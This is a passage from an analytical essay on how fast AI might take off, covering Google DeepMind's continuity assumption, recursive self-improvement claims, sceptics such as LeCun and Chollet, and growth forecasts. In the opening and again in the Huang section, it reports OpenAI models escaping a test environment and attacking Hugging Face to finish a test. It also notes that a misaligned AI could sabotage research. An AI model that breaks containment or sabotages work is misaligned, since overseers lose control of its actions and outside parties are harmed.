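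Days before the podcast came out, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find material that would help them finish the test. This was not the uneventful passage Altman had hoped for thirteen months earlier, but it fits a smooth curve of progress quite well. A model's skill at breaking out of a closed system can improve a little with each version, and outsiders will see nothing until a version succeeds.

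The incident came up again in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), which Ben Thompson published in his newsletter, Stratechery, on 4 September. He and Brockman debated whether OpenAI had taken security seriously before the incident, and also discussed productivity, AGI and the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. None of the interview's nine headings is about takeoff speed, so it is weak evidence of whether Brockman shares Altman's view. Schulman's view contrasts more clearly with Altman's. In 2024 he thought sudden jumps in ability were possible, which would mean the curve won't be smooth.

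## Google and Google DeepMind on continuity, missing breakthroughs and faster improvement

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety work, is the most technical statement any AI company has published on takeoff speed. One of its central questions is whether AI will improve in sudden jumps, as Schulman thought possible. Shah and colleagues expected AI to improve smoothly as developers put in more computing power and research effort, but warned that it might still improve extremely fast in calendar time. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, spoke to wider audiences about the abilities AI still lacked and about a transformation ten times as fast as the Industrial Revolution.

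### The abilities Hassabis found missing

In May 2023 Hassabis told a Wall Street Journal event that AGI might be a few years away, perhaps within a decade. In January 2025 he told the Big Technology podcast that it was probably three to five years away, and in March he told reporters in London that it was five to ten years away. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). His estimates varied but stayed close to 2030 or a few years after it. His co-founder Shane Legg has changed his estimate less. In October 2023 he told Patel that he still put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%, as he had in 2011.

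The abilities Hassabis said AI was missing changed more than his predicted date for AGI. In January 2025 he named reasoning, long-term memory, hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones) and the ability to invent hypotheses. That December he thought AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs. NDTV's *A Tale Of Two Strategies* reported that in Davos a month later he named scientific creativity, reasoning and real-world experiments. Infobae's *El debate que sacudió Davos* (2026) reported that he considered original hypotheses the highest level of scientific creativity and thought AI still could not produce them. Neither account mentions planning or memory, though newspapers rarely print a complete list.

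This view about timelines also has implications for takeoff speed. An AI that cannot think of a new hypothesis cannot set its own research agenda, so people must stay involved until someone supplies the missing ability. After that, AI research could quickly become fully automated. Hassabis would only call a system AGI if it could invent as well as the best scientists, and such a system could presumably do AI research from its first day. His demanding definition therefore puts AGI later, but it may also shorten the time between AGI and superintelligence.

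### Ten times bigger and ten times faster

Hassabis told The Guardian in August 2025 that the change AI brings would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and maybe ten times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, a change at that speed would take about a decade.

The claim is far stronger if his other figure, ten times as much change, is also taken literally. Ten times the change in a tenth of the time would bring a hundred times as much change each year as the Industrial Revolution did. If he meant only that the yearly pace would be ten times higher, a change ten times as big would still take a century. He presumably did not intend such exact arithmetic, and the safest reading is "about a century's change in about a decade".

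Read that way, his forecast closely matches Amodei's "compressed 21st century" in biology. Shah and colleagues also cited an estimate by Moorhouse and MacAskill that AI is more likely than not to bring at least a century of technological progress within a decade. All three forecasts describe changes in science or society, which can take a decade even if AI itself goes from human level to superintelligence in months. A takeoff that lasted a decade would be slow in the sense most company leaders use.

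### Smooth in the inputs, fast by the calendar

Thirty people, including Legg, wrote the April 2025 paper. They planned for "Exceptional AGI", a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and thought it plausible that someone would build one by 2030.

Google DeepMind's paper "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as the inputs (computing power, research effort and data) grow fairly gradually. It explicitly makes no assumption about how fast capabilities will rise over time. It also describes as plausible a scenario in which AI automates research, which then produces more and better AI in "a runaway positive feedback loop".

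These two positions would conflict only if the inputs always grew at the same speed. Suppose a laboratory's models improve by one grade whenever its research effort doubles. If it starts with 1,000 researchers and doubles its staff every two years, it will take eight years to reach 16,000 researchers and gain four grades. If it instead builds an AI as good as its researchers and starts 15,000 copies the following week, it will have the equivalent of 16,000 researchers and can expect the same four grades as soon as the work is done. Both cases follow the same line on a chart of capability against research effort, but capability rises much faster over time in the second.

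Shah and colleagues wrote that if AI reaches expert level at machine-learning research, there is "a significant chance" of a large jump with respect to time, even though their assumption would still hold.

They wanted the assumption because, if each increase in inputs brings only a limited gain, a company can test its safety methods as it goes and prepare for the next few steps instead of for an arbitrarily powerful AI. They could tolerate surprises that were rare, confined to narrow skills, and too small to take a model from hopeless to reliable at a task in one step. To keep up with a fast loop, they proposed using AI for safety research too. In the example, the laboratory would assign some of its 15,000 copies to safety so that the safety work behind each grade did not fall.

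This is a reasonable answer for a laboratory, but it does not help a parliament, which cannot add members the way a laboratory can add copies of an AI. It also relies on the copies being trustworthy. Shah and colleagues noted that a misaligned AI could sabotage the research it was given, and that they could not predict whether automation would help safety research as much as capability research. If it helped capability research more, they wrote, companies might have to invest more in automating safety research. Continuity also gives a laboratory the chance to learn from each step, but the laboratory must still choose to stop long enough to look at the results.

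### The evidence for continuity

Progress tends to be gradual when thousands of people work on improving something, because they split the problem into many parts. If the parts depend on one another, the unsolved ones limit the gain from solving any one of them. If they don't, a leap in one is diluted by ordinary progress in the rest. As historical evidence, Shah and colleagues cited a search by Grace and others for sudden leaps in past technologies. Grace and others found several that each equalled more than a century of earlier progress, but Grace concluded from the search that such a leap in AI was fairly unlikely.

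The rest of the evidence comes from AI models. In one study, researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of its computing power. But in another, forecasts of overall scores for models with ten times the computing power were off by up to 20 points, so a model forecast to score 50% might score anywhere from 30% to 70%. On single tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to over 90% in one step, such as GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems. These jumps came with roughly a tenfold increase in computing power.

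They admitted that an outsider might discover a cheap technique that suddenly makes models already in public use much more capable. They also wrote that a large enough paradigm change could invalidate the assumption, in which case they would have to rethink their whole approach.

The paper and Hassabis's view could conflict over that last caveat. If AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs, capability may jump when they come, because of the compute overhang that Altman worried about in 2023. The two views are compatible if the breakthroughs are like most past ones, which worked poorly at first and improved as people scaled them up. Shah and colleagues thought a new training method might improve abruptly on existing ones, but considered it unlikely. Hassabis did not say how abruptly he expected the breakthroughs to improve capability.

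### Would the loop speed up or fade?

Shah and colleagues also put the open question about returns on research into a formula. In the growth model they used, A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the research effort going into it:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, I rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research. Whether progress speeds up or slows down then depends on the ratio r = λ/β. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

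The best data came from computer chess, where Erdil and colleagues had estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If β is 1, each doubling would then take about an eighth longer than the one before. At an r of 1.2, each would take about an eighth less time. The chess estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, so it does not rule out a runaway loop even in chess. In four other areas the median estimate was above 1, but the data were too limited to be sure that r really was.

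The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which makes its estimate of speed too high, and holds the number of chips constant, which makes the estimate too low. Shah and colleagues concluded only that a runaway loop was plausible enough to prepare for. Legg had written in 2011 that self-improvement "could be very fast, could be impossible". By 2025 he and his colleagues had a formula and some measurements, but they still could not rule out either outcome.

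### The argument at Davos

On 20 January 2026, six days before Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", he and Hassabis discussed the loop on stage in Davos. Amodei described it as building models that are good at coding and AI research, then using them to make the next generation. Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026) quoted him as saying that models might do everything software engineers do within 6 to 12 months, and "then it's a question of how fast that loop closes." He acknowledged that AI could not speed up some parts of the loop, such as making chips.

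According to an unofficial summary of the session on Stellar Moments, Hassabis was not sure that the loop would close at all without people. He agreed that AI was advancing quickly in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. But in the natural sciences someone has to test a prediction in a laboratory, which takes time, and AI was still poor at deciding what to test.

His point about laboratories counts more against a fast transformation of science than against a fast takeoff, because AI research involves much less waiting. His point about hypotheses applies to both. An AI that runs experiments perfectly but chooses dull ones would still need a person to choose better ones, although a laboratory with enough chips could partly make up for poor choices by running more experiments.

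The disagreement at Davos about the self-improvement loop matters more for takeoff speed than the disagreement about timelines, though *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) presented the week's arguments as a dispute over timelines. If Hassabis's doubt about the loop is right, AI could reach human level in most respects by 2028 and then improve only as fast as the people directing it can work. Hassabis also said in Davos that a slightly slower pace would be good because society needed more time to solve the problems AI would bring.

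### What AlphaEvolve saved

Google already had a small working example of the loop. In May 2025 it announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models write many variants of a program, automatic tests score them, and the system builds the next round from the best ones. It works only on problems where a computer can score the answer, the kind Hassabis thought AI would master first.

AlphaEvolve made one of the small programs that multiply matrices during Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%, according to Google figures in Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, so Gemini helped speed up the training of its own successors.

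The gap between 23% and 1% is another case of Amdahl's law. A program that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time, so if that saved 1% of the whole, the program must have accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Google would need about 69 savings the size of AlphaEvolve's to halve the training time. Saving 1% of a large training run is worth a lot of money, but it is far from a takeoff. It is good evidence that the loop exists, but it doesn't show whether the next saving will be larger or smaller.

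### Autumn 2026

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026. In *Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Nolan (2026) described the change as coming during a major restructuring, after model delays and prominent departures. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) reported that he would become the unit's chairman and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. The previous chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving to found Discovery Loop, a start-up with investment from Google that aims to build AI that improves itself with little or no human help.

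Google's public statements about self-improvement became bolder over the next three months, but they came from different people. On 16 September Logan Kilpatrick, a member of Google DeepMind's technical staff, appeared on The Pomp Podcast. His remark circulated as "We're seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", and Freedom Bunker (2026), a partisan news site, quotes most of that sentence. He pointed out that Google had released new versions of Gemini only weeks apart, and said he hoped the gains from using AI in research would show in Gemini 4. Frequent releases are weak evidence of self-improvement, because a company can release more often by putting less into each version.

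On 14 October Google published a discussion of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, in which co-founder Sergey Brin said Google was beginning to step onto "that RSI treadmill". He added that researchers and the model now "work hand in hand to make the next version of the model", according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

Google DeepMind's safety report on Argon, which came out at about the same time, was much more reserved. According to a summary in the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), Google DeepMind had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and rated the risk of one as low for now. It based this partly on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of the production code, but people still had to correct about 88% of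 changes. Staff handed 11.9% of code changes over to an agent completely in September, up from 7.5% in April. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out what had gone wrong in training.

The report also measured capability on an internal index of 92 tests. Gemini had improved by 0.118 points a month since 1 April, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 1.3 times the old pace, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the ratio is well below the 1.9 that METR later found at Anthropic. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power rather than help from AI. If that explanation is right, Argon fits the continuity assumption well, since faster growth in inputs led to faster growth in capability.

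Brin's remark and the safety report are compatible if "RSI" means any loop in which AI helps to improve AI. Vihan Jain, who leads Google DeepMind's work on RSI, gave a more specific sign of change. He wrote on X that the loop speeds up when the team refining a model asks for time on Argon instead of raw chips. Argon also runs on chips, so a team that asks for it has decided that it gains more from extra research labour than from extra experiments. His post gave no measure of how much faster the team had become.

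Later in October Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, separated the two meanings of RSI more clearly than Brin had. "We are pretty far from the end state of RSI," he said in an interview reported in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, but he added that loops already ran "along with AI researchers" in parts of model development. He also said that Google's computing power in 2026 was limited by decisions he had made in 2024, and that everyone in the industry wished they had twice as much. If a better model makes Google want more chips, the company may wait two years for them. But Pichai thought some scarcity was useful because it pushed researchers to find more efficient algorithms, which can spread through a laboratory much faster than a new data centre can be built.

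On Alphabet's quarterly earnings call on 28 October, Pichai told investors that teams working on Chrome, advertising and search had used Argon to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, and that he expected further acceleration over the next 12 months, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. The blogger therandomarchivist, in *2027*, adds that Pichai credited AI with faster training and releases at Google, and gave RSI as the reason he expected more acceleration. He could expect this and still think full RSI was far away, since AI can speed up researchers for years without replacing them. The figures he gave investors came from product teams, so they don't show how much faster Gemini is improving.

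Hassabis has concentrated on the time before AGI. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* reported his appeal for safeguards during the "precious window before AGI arrives". The appeal makes sense whether he expects a fast or slow takeoff, but it is more pressing if the takeoff will be too short to prepare for once it starts.

In November Google DeepMind published *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay on that later period. The essay listed four routes from AGI to superintelligence: recursive self-improvement, larger models with more data, new technological paradigms, and better coordination among AI agents. Each could speed up the others, but if a law limited self-improvement, for instance, a company would still have the other three.

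## Senior AI figures who reject or play down an intelligence explosion

Hassabis doubted that AI could yet improve itself without people, but still expected AGI by about 2030 and a very fast transformation after it. Other senior figures are more sceptical, though about different things. François Chollet, who designed a well-known series of reasoning tests for AI, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, have all denied that AI will leap far beyond human level in a short time. Sutskever and Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, expect superintelligence but question the usual route to it or whether companies should race to build it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Andrew Ng, an AI teacher and investor, mostly dispute milestones, dates or dangers, and have said little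 about how fast AI would improve once it matched people. All of these people have commercial interests. Huang sells the chips that AI companies need, for example, and LeCun is building an alternative to the models he criticises.

### LeCun on the limits of language models

On 16 September 2026, shortly after Amodei had called for a slower race, LeCun spoke at Sciences Po in Paris about large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. He said LLMs were very limited and offered no viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026). If he is right, the companies that predict a takeoff will not reach the level needed to start one.

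LeCun's best-known argument compares the data used to train a model with the data a small child takes in. Kiến Thức's *"Bố già AI" bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* gives his figures. A typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens of roughly three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 115 terabytes. The child has received more data than the model, almost none of it text. LeCun concludes that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. His company, AMI Labs, works on "world models", which build an internal picture of their surroundings and predict how it will change.

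However, the number of bytes in data is a poor measure of how much can be learned from it. Visual data is nearly identical from one moment to the next, and a year's video of an empty room would take up more storage than the text of a library. Children who are blind from birth receive no visual data and still learn to talk and reason. AI research is also done on computers, so a model that could not load a dishwasher might still be able to design its successor.

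The results of 2026 count against LeCun too. ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's tests, puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle worlds where it has to work out the rules and the goal. The best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for OpenAI's new model on the standard set-up. Companies built such models by extending LLMs, which LeCun had called a dead end, though he could answer that they now learn from much more than next-word prediction. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported the organisers' warning that their closed, predictable puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

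In November a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, with Claude's help, and Musk posted about entering the singularity. Nobody had yet confirmed the proof. LeCun did not change his position. According to Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, he responded that AI still could not do physical tasks that a child picks up naturally.

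His doubts about LLMs mostly concern timelines. He has separately rejected a fast takeoff, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that AGI would arrive through gradual progress and would not be an event. But these two views are in tension. If AI needs a new kind of model and someone finds it in, say, 2032, they could run it on data centres that companies built for LLMs. The takeoff would then come later, but this compute overhang could make it faster.

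### Chollet on surroundings and bottlenecks

Chollet made the fullest case against an explosion in a 2017 essay, written while he was an engineer at Google. He first titled it "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" and later changed "impossibility" to "implausibility". Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said a human brain is specialised in being human and might not survive more than a few days in an octopus's body. He also cited a theorem that no method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replied that most of those possible problems have no pattern to learn, whereas the real world is full of patterns. He gave the example of a simple rule that estimates how often a coin lands heads, which is useless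 for a fair coin but works for any biased one. After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule estimates the chance of another head at about two thirds. He argued that people are more general than this rule because they can also spot a repeating sequence that it would miss, even if nothing is perfectly general.

Chollet also pointed out that the cleverest people do not take over the world. He thought this showed that their surroundings, not their brains, hold them back, and that a superhuman AI would do little better in the same surroundings. Yudkowsky thought the range of human brains was too narrow to support that conclusion. The smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but that would not have shown that people could never reach the Moon. He added that AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, had overtaken all human knowledge of the board game Go after three days of playing against itself. But Go is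 a limited example because it gives a program instant and perfect feedback, which few scientific problems do.

Chollet next argued that it takes a civilisation to build AI, and that no single mind could do it. Yudkowsky countered with a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who had coordinated their moves online. Yudkowsky argued that human brains combine badly because they can only talk to each other, and that AI systems might not have that limitation.

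The argument that has lasted best is about bottlenecks. Chollet observed that many systems already improve themselves without exploding. For example, better robots make better robots, and wealth earns more wealth. When one part of such a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck. He wrote that scientific progress had been roughly linear over recent decades, and he told Fridman in 2019 that keeping it linear took exponentially growing resources.

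Yudkowsky agreed that recent science looked linear, but blamed human bureaucracy. To address bottlenecks, he imagined AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast but had only ordinary computers, and guessed that progress might speed up 50-fold. By Amdahl's law, he was assuming that researchers spend just under 2% of their time waiting for computers. He gave no evidence for that figure, and most of the disagreement depends on it. If it were 20%, progress would speed up only about fivefold.

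He also answered that complex systems can grow exponentially, since world output does. That is true, but world output has grown by a few percent a year for generations, which is too slow to count as an explosion.

A better reply to Chollet is that scientific research has so far depended on humans, and their discoveries have had little effect on the number of researchers. Suppose each step forward takes twice as much research as the last. If the amount of research doubles every decade, progress is linear, at one step a decade. But if each step produces AI that more than doubles the amount of research, progress accelerates. Whether AI research works this way is the open question about returns that Shah and colleagues could not settle.

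The newest evidence can support either side. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR credited about 80% of the acceleration it had measured at Anthropic to AI, "with substantial uncertainty". *Iron Makes Iron* records objections from researchers including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. Some objected that the published study lacked rigour, and others that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster and seemed to be driving the gains. If so, Anthropic fits Chollet's description of rapidly growing inputs and more modest results.

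Chollet has kept his argument about bottlenecks but changed his timeline. In 2017 he wrote that people would develop superhuman AIs "collectively over centuries", and that those AIs would be no better able than we are to build something greater than themselves. He now runs Ndea, a laboratory looking for an alternative to today's large models. An automatically generated summary by Summify, apparently of a talk in March 2026, has him predicting AGI as early as 2030, perhaps from a program of fewer than 10,000 lines. According to the summary, Ndea gives priority to recursive self-improvement and wants to take humans out of the loop. If the summary is accurate, Chollet has abandoned the claim that AI cannot build better AI, though he could still believe that self-improvement will not cause an intelligence explosion. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, doubts that the question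 matters much in practice, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way.

### Karpathy and Nadella on ordinary growth

Karpathy cites steady economic growth as evidence against a sudden break. In October 2025, while running an education start-up, he told Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could not yet learn from experience as an employee does and were not reliable enough at using computers.

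He based his caution on five years working on self-driving cars at Tesla. A demonstration that works 90% of the time is quick to build, he said, but each further nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. Tesla gained two or three nines while he was there. The extra nines matter because errors add up over a long task.

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing a 100-step task without an error |
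|---|---|
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

Karpathy expected AI's effect to blend into the roughly 2% annual growth of rich economies. He had looked for the effects of computers and the iPhone in the growth figures and could not find them, because each technology spread slowly and its effects became part of the same growth trend. In his view, an intelligence explosion had been under way for decades as people automated one task after another, and AI would continue it.

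Patel objected that earlier inventions helped workers, whereas AGI would be a worker that companies could copy billions of times. He also pointed out that economic growth has broken its trend before, when the Industrial Revolution raised it from a fraction of a percent to about 2% a year. Karpathy replied that Patel was assuming a finished superintelligence would suddenly appear, and that he saw no precedent for this.

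Karpathy's argument from reliability has a gap, because even if each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, it need not take the same amount of time. If AI does ten times as much of the work each year, the nines arrive ten times as fast. GDP is also slow to show AI progress, because AI output can triple every year for several years before it adds much to total output. The evidence on AI as a researcher supports Karpathy's view more. In the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Thickstun said that years of attempts to have AI train better AI, including Karpathy's own, had brought small improvements but no big creative leaps.

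Nadella dislikes announcements of AGI for a similar reason. In February 2025 he told Patel that a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that he would look at economic growth instead.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra bore out his complaint. Three days later, on 6 September 2026, Huang posted that "AGI has arrived". ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026) reproduces his post and the reply from Brockman, who said the AGI era was beginning but left people to choose which recent or coming model had started it. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year. The researcher Gary Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria for AGI he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que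 Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026).

Nadella is right that a milestone is not very informative without an agreed definition. But his objection is not relevant to takeoff speed, because AI can make research much faster even if people don't agree that it is AGI.

### Zuckerberg on slow progress

In a memo of 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had seen "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable". He thought superintelligence was in sight, but a year later he told staff that AI agents had progressed more slowly than he had expected.

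The disappointment matters to a takeoff because agents would have to do the research that drives one. It does not rule one out, since a self-feeding loop would also look slow in its first years. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, was less cautious than Zuckerberg in the autumn. After the Riemann proof was announced, Wang said that AI might soon automate much of scientific research, including AI research, according to Zoom Tech. Zuckerberg has revised how soon he expects results, but he has not denied that progress could later become very fast.

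### Huang and Ng on harmful talk

Huang objects to the fear more than to the forecasts of progress. At the All-In Summit in September 2026, he described RSI as a set of sensible engineering ideas, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. A model can store skills, reflect on its mistakes and practise on data it has generated. Engineers can add small adjustments without retraining the whole model, and later retrain it on what it has learned. Huang said that some people had "weaponised" the term to suggest that AI would spiral out of control. He argued that a company can run RSI internally but must still test a product before releasing it. He also listed alarming forecasts that he said had failed, such as the disappearance of radiologists.

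He is probably right that much of what companies call RSI is ordinary engineering. But testing a model before release protects customers, whereas the fear is about what the model might do inside the company before then. During a test in July, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Failed forecasts about radiologists are weak evidence about AI research, because that research doesn't need hospitals or patients.

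Huang also became more certain over the summer without giving new evidence. In August he said laboratories should pace themselves if they felt that AI was getting out of control, but by mid-September he put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He told CBS that such predictions were irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). The following week he questioned AI leaders' motives and called their predictions "hurtful" (Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*; Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). A zero risk by 2030 is compatible with a fast takeoff that starts in 2031, or with one that goes well. Huang also believes that AGI has arrived, so he may expect rapid progress, but he has not estimated how quickly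 AI will move beyond it.

Ng has opposed this kind of alarm for longer. In 2015, as chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He has since argued that AGI is overhyped and that for a long time people will be able to do many things AI cannot. In early 2026 he proposed a stricter test for AGI, in which a judge gives an AI and a skilled professional several days of real work at a computer.

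His comparison depends on a slow takeoff. Mars could become overpopulated only after many rockets had landed there, and the settlers would see the problem coming. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that AI development was more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe. The case for worrying early is strongest if the danger would follow soon after the first clear warning.

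A group including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun, and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic shared that concern in a warning published in September 2026. They wrote that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion and urged governments to act, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). Their warning makes it hard to dismiss the idea as unscientific, as Huang does, though it does not prove that an explosion is likely.

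### Sutskever and Suleyman between the camps

In November 2025 Sutskever, who was running Safe Superintelligence, the company he founded after leaving OpenAI, told Patel that just making models bigger would no longer transform AI and that the field had returned to an "age of research". His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. A teenager can learn to drive in hours, whereas a model needs enormous numbers of examples and may still fail on a slightly different task.

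In 2023 Sutskever wrote that superintelligence could arrive this decade. In 2025 he thought an AI that learned as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He also doubted a common account of the explosion, in which a company runs a vast number of copies of its best AI researcher. He said the copies would think alike, so each extra one would add less.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports similar doubts about forecasts in which human-level AI produces Amodei's "country of geniuses" in under a year. If a model needs many examples of each new skill, someone has to collect them, and faster thinking does not shorten that work much. The shortage of examples is less serious in coding and mathematics, where AI can generate and check its own. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has written that "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening".

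Sutskever nevertheless expected very rapid change once the learning problem was solved. Copies of the new AI could take different jobs throughout the economy and pool what they learned, which no group of people can do. Together they would amount to a superintelligence even if none improved its own code. He therefore expected takeoff to start later but thought it may still be fast. He had planned to build superintelligence without releasing anything along the way, but he told Patel he now saw more value in letting people see powerful AI gradually.

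Suleyman thinks AI could advance quickly and wants people to hold it back. In November 2025 he announced a Microsoft team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that stay under human control and work on particular problems such as medical diagnosis. He rejected the idea of a race to AGI. The next month he said that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape the company's control.

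A company that keeps this promise gives up some speed, and a rival that does not could overtake it. Suleyman's approach also depends on a narrow system staying narrow, which is difficult if a model good enough at medical research is also good at AI research. The Los Angeles Times reported that by September 2026 Microsoft, like OpenAI and xAI, had presented its own plan to increasingly automate AI development while keeping it under human supervision.

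## Claims about the speed of economic and job change

Nadella wants to judge AI by economic growth. This has a practical advantage over arguing about AGI, because governments publish figures for growth, productivity and unemployment on a fixed schedule. Musk, Amodei, Altman and Suleyman have all made forecasts about growth or jobs, some with deadlines. The growth forecasts range from 5% a year to more than 100%.

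### Growth rates and doubling times

An economy that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. At 3% a year that is 0.693 ÷ 0.0296, or about 23 years.

Nadella's test is economic growth of 10%, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Satya Nadella*. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is nonsensical benchmark hacking* gives his range as 5 to 10% and says he compared it to the Industrial Revolution. Britain's economy grew by at most about 2% a year during the Industrial Revolution. China later managed about 10% for three decades, but largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had. No country at the technological frontier has sustained such growth for long, so Nadella's test would be very hard to meet. He gave no date for meeting it.

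On 24 December 2025, Musk posted that "double-digit growth is coming within 12 to 18 months" and that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years, as ForkLog reported. That would put double-digit growth between late December 2026 and late June 2027. He did not specify whether he meant growth over a full year or one quarter's growth at an annual rate. A quarterly rate can reach double digits during a temporary rebound, as it did in the third quarter of 2020, when US output grew at an annual rate of more than 30% because businesses were reopening after lockdowns.

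OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects several other forecasts. Amodei thought AI could push economic growth to 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Musk endorsed the advice. OODA Loop takes this to mean growth of 100% a year, but Douglas didn't say how long each doubling would take, and two doublings in a decade would require growth of only about 15% a year.

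In his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman had suggested faster growth than Aschenbrenner did. He asked readers to imagine housing, food, education and everything else halving in price every two years for decades. If incomes stayed the same, people could buy twice as much every two years, which is growth of about 41% a year. He offered this as a rallying cry and gave no date for it.

| Growth a year | Years to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) | Who has used a figure like it |
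|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 | Roughly ordinary US growth |
| 5% | 14 | 1.6 | Nadella's lower figure |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 | Nadella's main test; the least that Musk's "double-digit" can mean |
| 15% | 5 | 4 | Top of Amodei's range |
| 30% | 2.6 | 14 | Aschenbrenner |
| 41% | 2 | 32 | Altman's thought experiment of 2021 |
| 100% | 1 | 1,024 | The least that Musk's "triple-digit" can mean |

The last row matches the one-year doubling in Christiano's definition of takeoff. Musk's two forecasts therefore differ greatly. Growth of 10% would be extraordinary for a rich country, but output would still take several years to double. An economy growing at 100% would produce more in its second year than a modern economy normally adds in half a century.

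### Who would lose their jobs, and when

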